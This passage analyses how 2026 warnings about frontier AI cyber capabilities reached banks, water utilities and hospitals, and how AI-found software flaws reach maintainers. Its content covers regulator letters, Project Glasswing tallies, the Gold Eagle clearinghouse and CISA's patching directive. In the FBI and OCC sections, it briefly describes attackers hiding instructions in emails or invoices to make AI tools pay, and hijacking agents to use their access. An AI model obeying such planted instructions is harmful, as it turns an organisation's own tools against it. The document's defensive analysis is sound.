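The advisory repeats the April recommendations but names the equipment. A water company could tell whether the advisory applied to it and when it had finished most of the work, much as it could with a flaw report but not with advice like "reduce your attack surface".

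A utility may not know that its controllers are exposed if an outside contractor set up the connection, a problem that general advice tends to miss. The agencies therefore also asked owners to send the advisory to their contractors and request the changes. The advisory was TLP:CLEAR, so owners could share it without asking permission.

The agencies did not say who the attackers were or how many organisations they had targeted. The campaign was already well under way when the agencies issued their August advisory. Greig reports that federal agencies had warned in July about Iran-linked hackers targeting controllers from several manufacturers, and that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions about two weeks before the advisory.

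The warnings about Artex also came late. Attackers had been using the tool since at least August, but the FBI did not issue its first notice until 13 November, at least 74 days later. By then attackers had stolen the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers through a compromised backup service, according to the FBI text in the Salina Post. Microsoft had published a warning a week before the FBI. CISA issued its alert 17 days after the FBI's, and a spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies attackers had breached.

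CISA's alert was shorter and less specific than the August advisory, but it contained advice that the April notices lacked. It named five attack tools and told defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and for security software that has stopped running. It also told organisations to decide in advance who may disconnect a system during an attack. Canadian officials had handled incidents in which attackers got privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing a target. At that speed, an intruder who arrives on a Saturday night could have privileged access before anyone reaches the manager who must approve a shutdown.

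The FBI's more detailed notice of 5 December lists 102 internet addresses linked to attacks, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This kind of information goes out of date quickly. The FBI warned organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because a harmless service may have taken it over since the attack. It also listed traces that Artex can leave behind, some of which attackers can easily change.

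The FBI's advice on how to organise defences should last longer. It recommends that systems revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, and that staff review the decision afterwards. Singapore had already recommended automated password resets and account lockouts in April. The FBI also recommends requiring a person's approval before any AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices can make a payment, since an attacker can hide instructions in the text.

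Automatic isolation is also risky, because a false alarm could cut off a system that patients depend on. A hospital would first have to work out which machines software can safely disconnect. CISA's advice to approve and test these actions before an attack is a good place to start.

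## How the warning reached banks, and what reached other sectors

The national cyber agencies posted most of their advice on public websites, where operators had to find it. Financial authorities could reach banks more quickly. In Washington, two senior officials warned the heads of several of America's largest banks in person on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The meeting at the US Treasury

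Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the bankers to a meeting at the Treasury's headquarters on Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), published that Friday, and the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) both put the meeting on Tuesday. A memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), gives the date as 7 April. Some other accounts give it as 8 April.

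The officials summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan couldn't attend, but his bank probably needed the briefing least because it was already one of Anthropic's launch partners. The meeting came together quickly partly by luck, since many of the executives were in Washington that day for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders.

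Bank executives received a spoken warning but no new rules. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026), the administration told them to take the model seriously and use it to look for flaws in their own systems. That advice was useful only to banks with access to the model, which several soon got. By mid-April, Morgan Stanley and BNY were testing it, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

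The warning contained little specific to banking. As Bloomberg noted, none of Anthropic's published examples concerned a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bessent also seems to have passed on claims his own department couldn't yet check, since the Treasury was still asking Anthropic for access a week later.

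### Britain's resilience group

By Sunday 12 April, officials at the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, were in urgent talks with the NCSC. The Standard's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic latest AI model* reported this, citing the *Financial Times*. The officials already had a way to reach the banks through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). The Bank of England and UK Finance, a trade body for more than 300 firms, chair the group jointly, according to Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting*. The NCSC also attends, so banks could question the government's cyber experts directly.

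The group met on 22 April and announced that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This is hard to accept as an independent finding, since the group represents the firms whose readiness was in question. A few weeks later, the group advised in its own guidance that firms might have to cut their repair times from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). That advice suggests the industry was not yet working at that speed.

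On 15 May the FCA published a joint statement from the three financial authorities to all regulated firms. The authorities asked boards to learn enough about frontier AI to set a strategy, and asked firms to fix flaws faster, check their suppliers, replace unsupported systems and consider whether they had the right insurance. They also wrote that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". The statement did not include AISI's caution that its test networks had no active defenders.

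According to a footnote, the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nonetheless reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. That reading seems right, because a bank that ignored the statement would not have broken a new rule but would find it harder to convince its supervisor that it was meeting the old ones.

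### The Canadian email

The Bank of Canada and the country's finance ministry met banks on 10 April, three days after the announcement. On 29 April the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, emailed their chief technology, information security and risk officers. These officers may have less power over budgets than the chief executives whom Bessent summoned, but they are much more directly involved in arranging repairs.

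The email became public after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request, according to GDN Online. In it, OSFI named Mythos and warned that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The government redacted much of the rest, but OSFI has also published a bulletin with almost the same wording, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence: Implications for Technology, Cyber Security, and Operational Resilience*, dated April 2026. The email probably carried that text. If so, the redactions hid nothing that would help an attacker.

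OSFI's bulletin is one of the better notices of the spring. It linked to AISI's evaluation and FS-ISAC's advisory, so a technology officer could read the evidence. It separated what OSFI already expected under three guidelines from measures that firms "can consider". It also warned that frequent patching can cause outages, and suggested dividing networks and restricting access when a firm can't install a patch immediately.

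Some of this clarity was lost in a law firm's summary for clients. McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* credits OSFI with guidance that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote. A bank relying on the summary could mistake a cyber agency's advice for its supervisor's expectations, which carry far more weight.

### Asia, Australia and the euro area

*Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026) reports that on 20 April Singapore's central bank, through a spokesperson answering reporters' questions, told financial institutions to "redouble efforts" on security and patch promptly. South Korea's Financial Services Commission had already held an emergency meeting with the security chiefs of banks and insurers. In Australia, the securities regulator ASIC followed the prudential regulator's April letter with an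 open letter on 8 May to all its licensees and market participants. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026) describes ASIC's letter as a call to strengthen their cyber defences urgently.

Hong Kong took longer to respond but offered banks more. On 2 June the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) wrote to the chief executive of every bank it supervises. Its *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would become faster and larger, check whether they could recover from a breach, and reconsider any decision not to keep an extra, secure backup of their data. The HKMA also announced a task force, partly to address "information asymmetry" between countries, and a new framework for testing how banks cope once an attacker is inside. It planned a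 trial with selected banks for late 2026.

The city's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) came closest to setting new requirements. It wrote to brokers and other licensed firms on the same day and attached a list of recommended controls. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that the SFC generally expected certain firms, including large retail brokers that trade electronically, to adopt all of them. The HKMA mostly referred banks to existing rules. A new code of practice for banks that count as critical infrastructure also came into operation that day, but its legal basis was an existing law on protecting computer systems.

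European authorities had less information to pass on. In mid-April, some regulators and executives told the *Financial Times* that they knew little about the model because most of them had been unable to test it. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was still "contemplating what is the right answer" but was not starting from scratch, since it had been hiring cyber specialists after gaining powers over banks' key technology suppliers. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, doubted that any governance framework existed for such models.

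Two international bodies might have narrowed this gap. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, a global group of financial authorities, at the request of its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. GFMA's *AI Newsletter May 2026* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, "took note" of the threat and promised to keep monitoring it. The briefing was much the more useful of the two to an authority that couldn't test Mythos Preview itself.

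| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | From | To | What they passed on | Effect on requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Heads of several of the largest banks | Spoken warning | None |
| 20 April | 13 | Singapore's central bank | Financial institutions, through the press | Call to find and patch flaws | None |
| 29 April | 22 | OSFI | Technology, security and risk chiefs | Warning and suggested practices | Relied on existing guidelines |
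| 8 May | 31 | ASIC | All licensees and market participants | Open letter urging stronger defences | Mainly raised attention |
| 15 May | 38 | FCA, Bank of England, UK Treasury | All regulated firms | List of steps to take | Reinforced existing rules |
| 2 June | 56 | HKMA | Heads of all banks | Instructions to review defences and recovery | Mostly relied on existing rules |
| 2 June | 56 | SFC | All licensed firms | Detailed list of controls | Some firms expected to adopt every control |
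| 4 November | 211 | US Comptroller of the Currency | Its own examiners | Framework on banks' use of AI | None formally |

### What American regulators did next

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, praised the Treasury meeting in a speech on 1 May and promised that regulators would keep communicating the risks to banks. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for the model. She wrote that the administration was meanwhile cutting the number of bank examiners and weakening their powers.

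Warren objected most specifically to a rule that two bank regulators had proposed the previous October. It would let examiners act on an "unsafe or unsound" practice only if material harm to the bank's finances was likely, not merely possible or plausible. Warren opposes the administration's banking policy generally, and she acknowledged that cybersecurity failings could still qualify under the rule. But a capability finding is hard to fit to this standard, because AISI can show that a model is able to take over a weakly defended network, but not that anyone is likely to use it against a particular bank.

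On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. Unlike the April warning, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is about banks' own use of AI, in work such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Under the framework, examiners should concentrate on what happens if the AI makes a mistake. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports the OCC's example that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model used only internally.

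The framework's short section on cybersecurity suggests that a bank treat an AI agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). This is useful because an attacker who hijacks an agent gets whatever access the bank gave it. But it won't help an examiner judge whether a bank could withstand an attacker using a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

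The OCC wrote that the framework sets no enforceable standards, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Schroeder notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway. There is a good argument for the OCC's approach, since a bank should protect its payment system whether the attacker is a person or a model, and a rule about one kind of AI would soon be out of date. The drawback is that a capability finding can show that the threat has changed greatly without automatically changing what examiners check.

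Congress had a chance to ask about this on 1 December, when the heads of the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration testified alongside Bowman. But Representative Pete Sessions asked mainly about the regulators' own computers. Someone had broken into part of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau the week before. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that the officials talked about new hires, audits and budgets. Only Bowman said much about banks, telling Sessions that the Federal Reserve works closely with the industry to understand how firms use AI to find and patch flaws.

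### Why banks heard first

Financial authorities already knew whom to call. The Federal Reserve has a network of examiners who know the banks' operations, Britain had CMORG, and OSFI could write to the three officers at each firm who would have to deal with the problem. A few calls also reach much of the industry. American regulators class all the banks summoned to the Treasury as important to the stability of the financial system.

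That importance gave the authorities a strong reason to act quickly. In a blog post of 7 May, International Monetary Fund staff warned that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency. Regulators already required banks to hold some capital against such losses, so bank boards were familiar with cyber risk before Mythos Preview.

Banks also had plans and exercises to build on. The HKMA could ask them to rehearse a faster attack within their existing resilience programmes, and the British authorities could refer firms to practices they had published in October 2025. An operator that has never rehearsed an attack has to develop plans and exercises first.

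Large banks can afford security teams and expensive models, but they may still be slow to fix flaws. Warren's letter cites a report that financial firms suffered more data breaches in 2025 than any other industry, for the second year running. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, as saying that most institutions had "nothing built to absorb this volume" of flaws, and that nobody clearly owned the job of fixing them quickly. The largest banks heard the warning on 7 April, which shortened the first part of their delay, but their managers still had to reduce the time it took to fix the flaws.

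### Small banks and foreign banks

Bowman said in May that "banks of all sizes" were worried about getting access to Mythos Preview. The chief executives of community banks (small local lenders) and credit unions (lenders owned by their customers) were not at the Treasury meeting. They could read FS-ISAC's public advisory in April, and those in New York could learn from the state's letters in May. The OCC's November framework covers community banks, but its main instruction is that examiners adjust their questions to a bank's size, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

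A meeting can be held quickly but includes only a few people. The HKMA's letter took 56 days but gave every bank in Hong Kong the same text at the same time. American officials could have both met the largest banks on 7 April and sent everyone else a one-page summary that week, since nothing reported from the meeting would have helped an attacker.

For a small bank, its suppliers' access to the model may matter more than its own. Broadridge, which provides technology to many financial firms, joined Project Glasswing in June to search its own systems for flaws. Its customers benefit from any repairs without running the model themselves. They still have to install updates on the machines they manage, and a bank with a two-person technology team may struggle if several suppliers send urgent updates in the same week. Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws could help with that.

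Access was just as uneven between countries. At the end of May, Bailey said British banks had still not worked out how to get Mythos Preview, about six weeks after Morgan Stanley confirmed it was testing the model. Canada's government had access, but it was unclear whether any Canadian bank did. Banks in the euro area appeared to have no access, according to The Next Web's *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

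In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version. Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer and began restoring them on 1 July. A foreign bank that had built its repair programme around an American model would have had to plan for losing it without notice. Bailey argued that no country could handle the risk alone because banks are so closely connected. If he is right, large American banks also benefit when their European counterparts can find their own flaws.

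### Water utilities and hospitals

Outside finance, communications companies in Britain also received the warning from their regulator, Ofcom, which wrote to them in April. The water and health sectors are harder to reach this way because they include thousands of separate organisations, many of them small.

American water utilities got detailed advice when federal agencies issued the 19 August advisory on Siemens controllers, but dozens of utilities had already reported intrusions by then.

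Thirteen days later, on 1 September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported test evidence that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack the kinds of controller that water utilities and other industries use. It is unclear whether anyone sent the results to utilities directly, but unless the testers had shared them privately well beforehand, they gave utilities little or no warning time. The practical loss may have been small, since a utility that had followed the August advice and taken its controllers off the internet would already have closed an easy way in for attackers, with or without Claude's help.

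On 13 May, 98 days before the August advisory, AISI reported Mythos Preview's success on its simulated industrial plant. A water company could have used that time to find out which of its controllers were connected to the internet, a job that doesn't require knowing which model an attacker will use. British financial firms received their joint statement two days after AISI's result, though nobody had tested the model on a simulated bank.

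The best-documented routes to hospitals are general ones: the June expansion of Project Glasswing, Trump's instruction to CISA to help rural hospitals, and public alerts.

Health authorities may have done more in private. OSFI's email became public only after a journalist asked for it, so an outsider could easily miss a direct warning of this kind. A hospital could use most of OSFI's bulletin with few changes, especially the advice on what to do when a patch has to wait. But it would be harder to deliver, because OSFI could address its email to a chief information security officer at each large bank, while a small hospital or water company may not have one.

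## How software flaws found by AI reach the people who must fix them

In their letters, the regulators mostly told firms to patch faster, but firms can't install a patch until someone has written it. In 2026, AI models found flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers, many of them volunteers, could fix them. Even a finished patch often has to pass through another company before a bank or hospital can install it.

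### One flaw in wolfSSL

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free code library for making secure connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an attack that forges certificates, the digital documents websites use to prove their identity. Anthropic explained in its May report on Project Glasswing that an attacker could use a forged certificate to run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to customers.

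A flaw reported by a model is only a candidate until a person has checked it. Anthropic sends many of its candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. Maintainers don't learn about these flaws until the reviewers have finished.

The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a fix and release a corrected version. Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but this average can only include flaws that maintainers have already patched. Under its coordinated disclosure policy, Anthropic keeps the details private until its 90-day deadline. If a patch comes out sooner, it instead waits about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. The wolfSSL patch was out by 22 May.

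The flaw also has a public identifier, CVE-2026-5194, so that security software and advisories can refer to it by the same name. Anthropic leaves the decision to publish an advisory to maintainers, and some release a fix without one. An administrator then sees what looks like a routine update and has no particular reason to install it quickly.

Hospitals usually get wolfSSL as part of a device they buy, so the device's manufacturer has to add the corrected code to its own software, test the result and send it to customers. The hospital may not know that it needs the fix. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, many commercial products rely on open-source code, but few companies document it. After attackers exploited Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected products.

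### 37,966 candidates and 629 patches

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figure for candidate flaws covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
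| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. They judged 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed (94.2%) to be real. Only 1,862 flaws had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or were unlikely to be fixed by maintainers. But Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws because it and its reviewers lack the capacity.

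Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports, almost two thirds of the total, to maintainers without an outside check. Some maintainers ask for this. Skipping the check gets reports to maintainers sooner, but leaves them to identify the false alarms themselves.

The maintainers' backlog is growing. In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws and learned of 532 more patches, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need about 3.8 years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is probably too high, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic misses some patches released without an advisory. But maintainers also get reports from others, and in May some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

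In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had partly explained the lack of patches in May by saying that most of the 90-day periods had only just begun. That was reasonable then, but the last of those periods ended in August. At least 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch in November, even if every patch known by then fixed one of those flaws.

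The totals are somewhat uncertain. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's summary figures with its detailed list and found 421 patched flaws in the summary but 202 in the list. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could have made the same comparison. Anthropic had updated the list only twice, which may explain part of the gap.

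Garrity also found that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, reviewed five reported flaws and confirmed one. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The 94.2% rate covers thousands of findings, so the curl result doesn't refute it, but the rate also includes real bugs in code that an attacker can't normally reach.

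Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws on the list before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. If other researchers are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for review, attackers may be too.

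### Why Mozilla was faster

The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 were in its own code, so its engineers could check each flaw, write the fix and choose the release date without having to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report. Firefox also installs updates automatically by default, so most users get the fixes without doing anything.

Other companies have had similar success with their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that uses Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to companies repairing their own software, though the flaws may also have been easier to fix.

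By late May, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including 400 at the internet company Cloudflare, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had patched. It withheld most of the details to protect users who had not yet installed updates.

### Gold Eagle

The US government's main response to this backlog is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced on 14 July. Its legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, in which President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary. Trump wanted the clearinghouse to prevent duplicate searches, confirm flaws, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute patches.

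The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with CISA and the Department of War. Gold Eagle relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it created no new legal powers.

Anyone can report a flaw found by AI to Gold Eagle through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. Reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in VINCE for coordinated disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Government and industry engineers are supposed to rank the flaws and help fix them.

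Gold Eagle is meant to send confirmed flaws, with advice on fixing them, to software makers, federal agencies and operators. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that officials were still building a way to distribute this information without leaks when they announced the programme. Gold Eagle was therefore collecting unfixed flaws before its distribution system was finished.

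Even submitting a report is a little confusing. The White House presented VINCE as the entrance to Gold Eagle, but CISA later told people making "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE. A researcher who found a flaw partly by hand and partly with Claude could reasonably wonder whether their report counted as traditional.

As of early December, there appears to be no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received, passed on or helped to fix. The White House said in July that the work had begun but gave no numbers. In August Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline, warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Anthropic's figures are untidy, but Garrity was able to check them and found mistakes.

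### Objections to the clearinghouse

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating repairs is not the Treasury's mission. Researchers and software makers have built trust with Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre over decades and have working relationships with CISA, but in her view they have neither with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, added that Congress had given this job to CISA. The government answers that CISA helps run Gold Eagle. That is a fair answer if CISA and Carnegie Mellon do the technical work, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury should be in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos Preview, and K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), interprets the Treasury's statements as a sign that financial firms will get attention first, so organisations in other sectors, such as water companies, might well prefer that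 another agency manage the programme.

Moussouris also warned that Carnegie Mellon's centre has too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute replied that automation and AI will analyse and rank reports before the centre gets them. This should help with duplicates, but the maintainers are the ones falling behind, and they still have to write the patches.

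*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by contributing flaws to the hub. A bank's report might, for example, show that it knew about a weakness months before an attacker used it.

The government's reply depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the Act protects companies that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits and regulatory action, but it advised companies to ask their lawyers whether the Act covered everything they might do through Gold Eagle. Congress had extended the Act only until 30 September 2026, so a bank deciding in early September whether to contribute could not know if the protection would last another month. The administration asked for a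 ten-year renewal, and a senior official admitted that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without one.

The rules for joining are also unclear. Anyone can submit a flaw, but at the launch the administration did not name the companies taking part, though Anthropic had said it would take part. Two weeks later, Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, still listed open questions for companies. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said the lack of detail about protections could make companies hesitate to report flaws, especially before a fix exists.

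Moussouris pointed out that a store of unfixed flaws will also attract spies and criminals. The private sector already has several similar schemes, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Athena, which is run by the security company Chainguard. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes any state-run clearinghouse and presents Project Glasswing as a better, decentralised model. Glasswing has been good at finding flaws, but its own figures show that private coordination hasn't solved the shortage of people to fix them. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to private schemes.

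The critics were most positive about Gold Eagle's potential to tell operators which patches matter. The government knows more than most companies about what hostile states and criminals are targeting. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that explaining a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thought such guidance could help small local governments, which can't investigate every flaw themselves.

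### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA can order most civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but it can't order a hospital to. On 10 June it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two older directives on patching. CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

Agencies set the deadline for each flaw by answering four questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

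- Can the public reach the affected machine, for example over the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

The shortest deadline is three calendar days, so an agency whose three days start on a Friday has until Monday. According to Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*, other combinations of answers give an agency 14 or 60 days, and the least risky flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. In some cases an agency must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch.

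That check matters because an agency that installs a patch within an hour of its release may still have an intruder on its network. In March the security company Mandiant reported that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, and each agency works out which of its own machines are exposed. This saves a lot of work, but by November, Anthropic's 5,087 reports had led to only 230 CVE records. A fix that a maintainer releases quietly, without a CVE number, won't go through this sorting, however serious the flaw was.

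The directive doesn't bind private companies, but it affects some that supply the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. Agencies must also review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA's acting director encouraged everyone else to adopt similar practices.

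Many organisations fix flaws far more slowly than this. Tenable, a company that sells tools for managing flaws, cites a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These flaws were already public and attackers were already using them, so better discovery would not have helped with the 74% that organisations had not fully fixed.

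### Equipment that has to keep running

Anthropic's list includes a serious flaw in open62541, a free library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Before a utility can install a fix, the equipment maker has to build the new version of the library into an update and test it. The utility may then have to wait for a planned shutdown. The IAPS survey found that only 15% of organisations patched such systems at least monthly.

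Some industrial systems are too specialised for their owners to patch, but the owners can still isolate a machine or block an attacker's way in. A water company could block the network port named in the August advisory on Siemens controllers without stopping its pumps. Action1's account of BOD 26-04 suggests that CISA also accepts mitigation, since federal agencies can meet the three-day deadline by mitigating a flaw instead of patching it.

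An advisory is close to useless for this equipment if its only instruction is "install the update." The report should also explain how to block the attack, and somebody has to write that explanation before the flaw becomes public. Anthropic's outside reviewers might be able to write it for an open-source library, but only the equipment maker is likely to know which connections a particular pump needs.

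### Does faster discovery help if installation stays slow?

A patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the flaw was. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Finding a flaw can therefore expose an organisation to attack sooner if it takes months to install the patch.

Whether the organisation ends up worse off depends on when attackers would have found the flaw by themselves. Suppose that they would have found it on day t, and that without the defenders' discovery nobody would have patched it for H days. The organisation would then have been exposed for H − t days. If the defenders publish a patch on day 0, and attackers understand it at once, the organisation is exposed for L days, where L is the time it takes to install the patch. The patch reduces its exposure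 if

L < H − t

The table applies this over one year to the invented bank and hospital from earlier. The bank needed 60 days to act and the hospital needed 200.

| Invented figures, in days exposed | No patch | Bank, patch installed on day 60 | Hospital, patch installed on day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have found the flaw on day 100 | 265 | 60 | 200 |
| Attackers would have found the flaw on day 300 | 65 | 60 | 200 |

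The bank gains whether attackers would have found the flaw early or late. The hospital gains 65 days if they would have found it early, but loses 135 days if late. As attackers get better models, they find flaws sooner and t falls, so the case for finding and patching flaws gets stronger even for slow organisations. A machine that nobody can patch or isolate always loses from publication, because L is infinite.

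The number of flaws also overstates the work for operators, who install updates rather than individual fixes. An IT department could deal with all 271 of Mozilla's flaws by installing one version of Firefox. But a hospital with equipment from dozens of manufacturers may have to test dozens of updates on different schedules, and it needs reliable severity ratings to decide which to install first. A model that rates nine in ten flaws as high or critical is of very little help in that decision.

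Finding more flaws is therefore most useful in software that updates itself, such as browsers, and in cloud services, where the supplier can install the fix for everyone. For hospitals and utilities, paying for more maintenance staff would probably do more good now than paying for more scanning. When CISA reviewed real AI-assisted attacks in November, it found attackers still targeting the same flaws as before, many of which already have patches.

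## What earlier threat-intelligence sharing achieved

American companies and government agencies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since the late 1990s. Most of these warnings describe a particular attacker, malicious program or software flaw, so they are much narrower than a finding about what an AI model can do. But auditors and researchers have had years to measure whether the warnings arrived, were accurate and were acted on. It is too early for comparable evidence on the 2026 warnings.

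### From the first ISACs to the 2015 Act

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which aimed to protect banks, power grids and other critical systems from attack. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government needed their help. The directive gave each sector a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking, and encouraged companies to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which would collect their reports, remove identifying details and send warnings to industry and government. Clinton left the center's design largely to the companies.

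The directive described a single centre, but industries set up their own. Financial firms opened FS-ISAC in 1999, and centres for electricity, water, health and other sectors followed.

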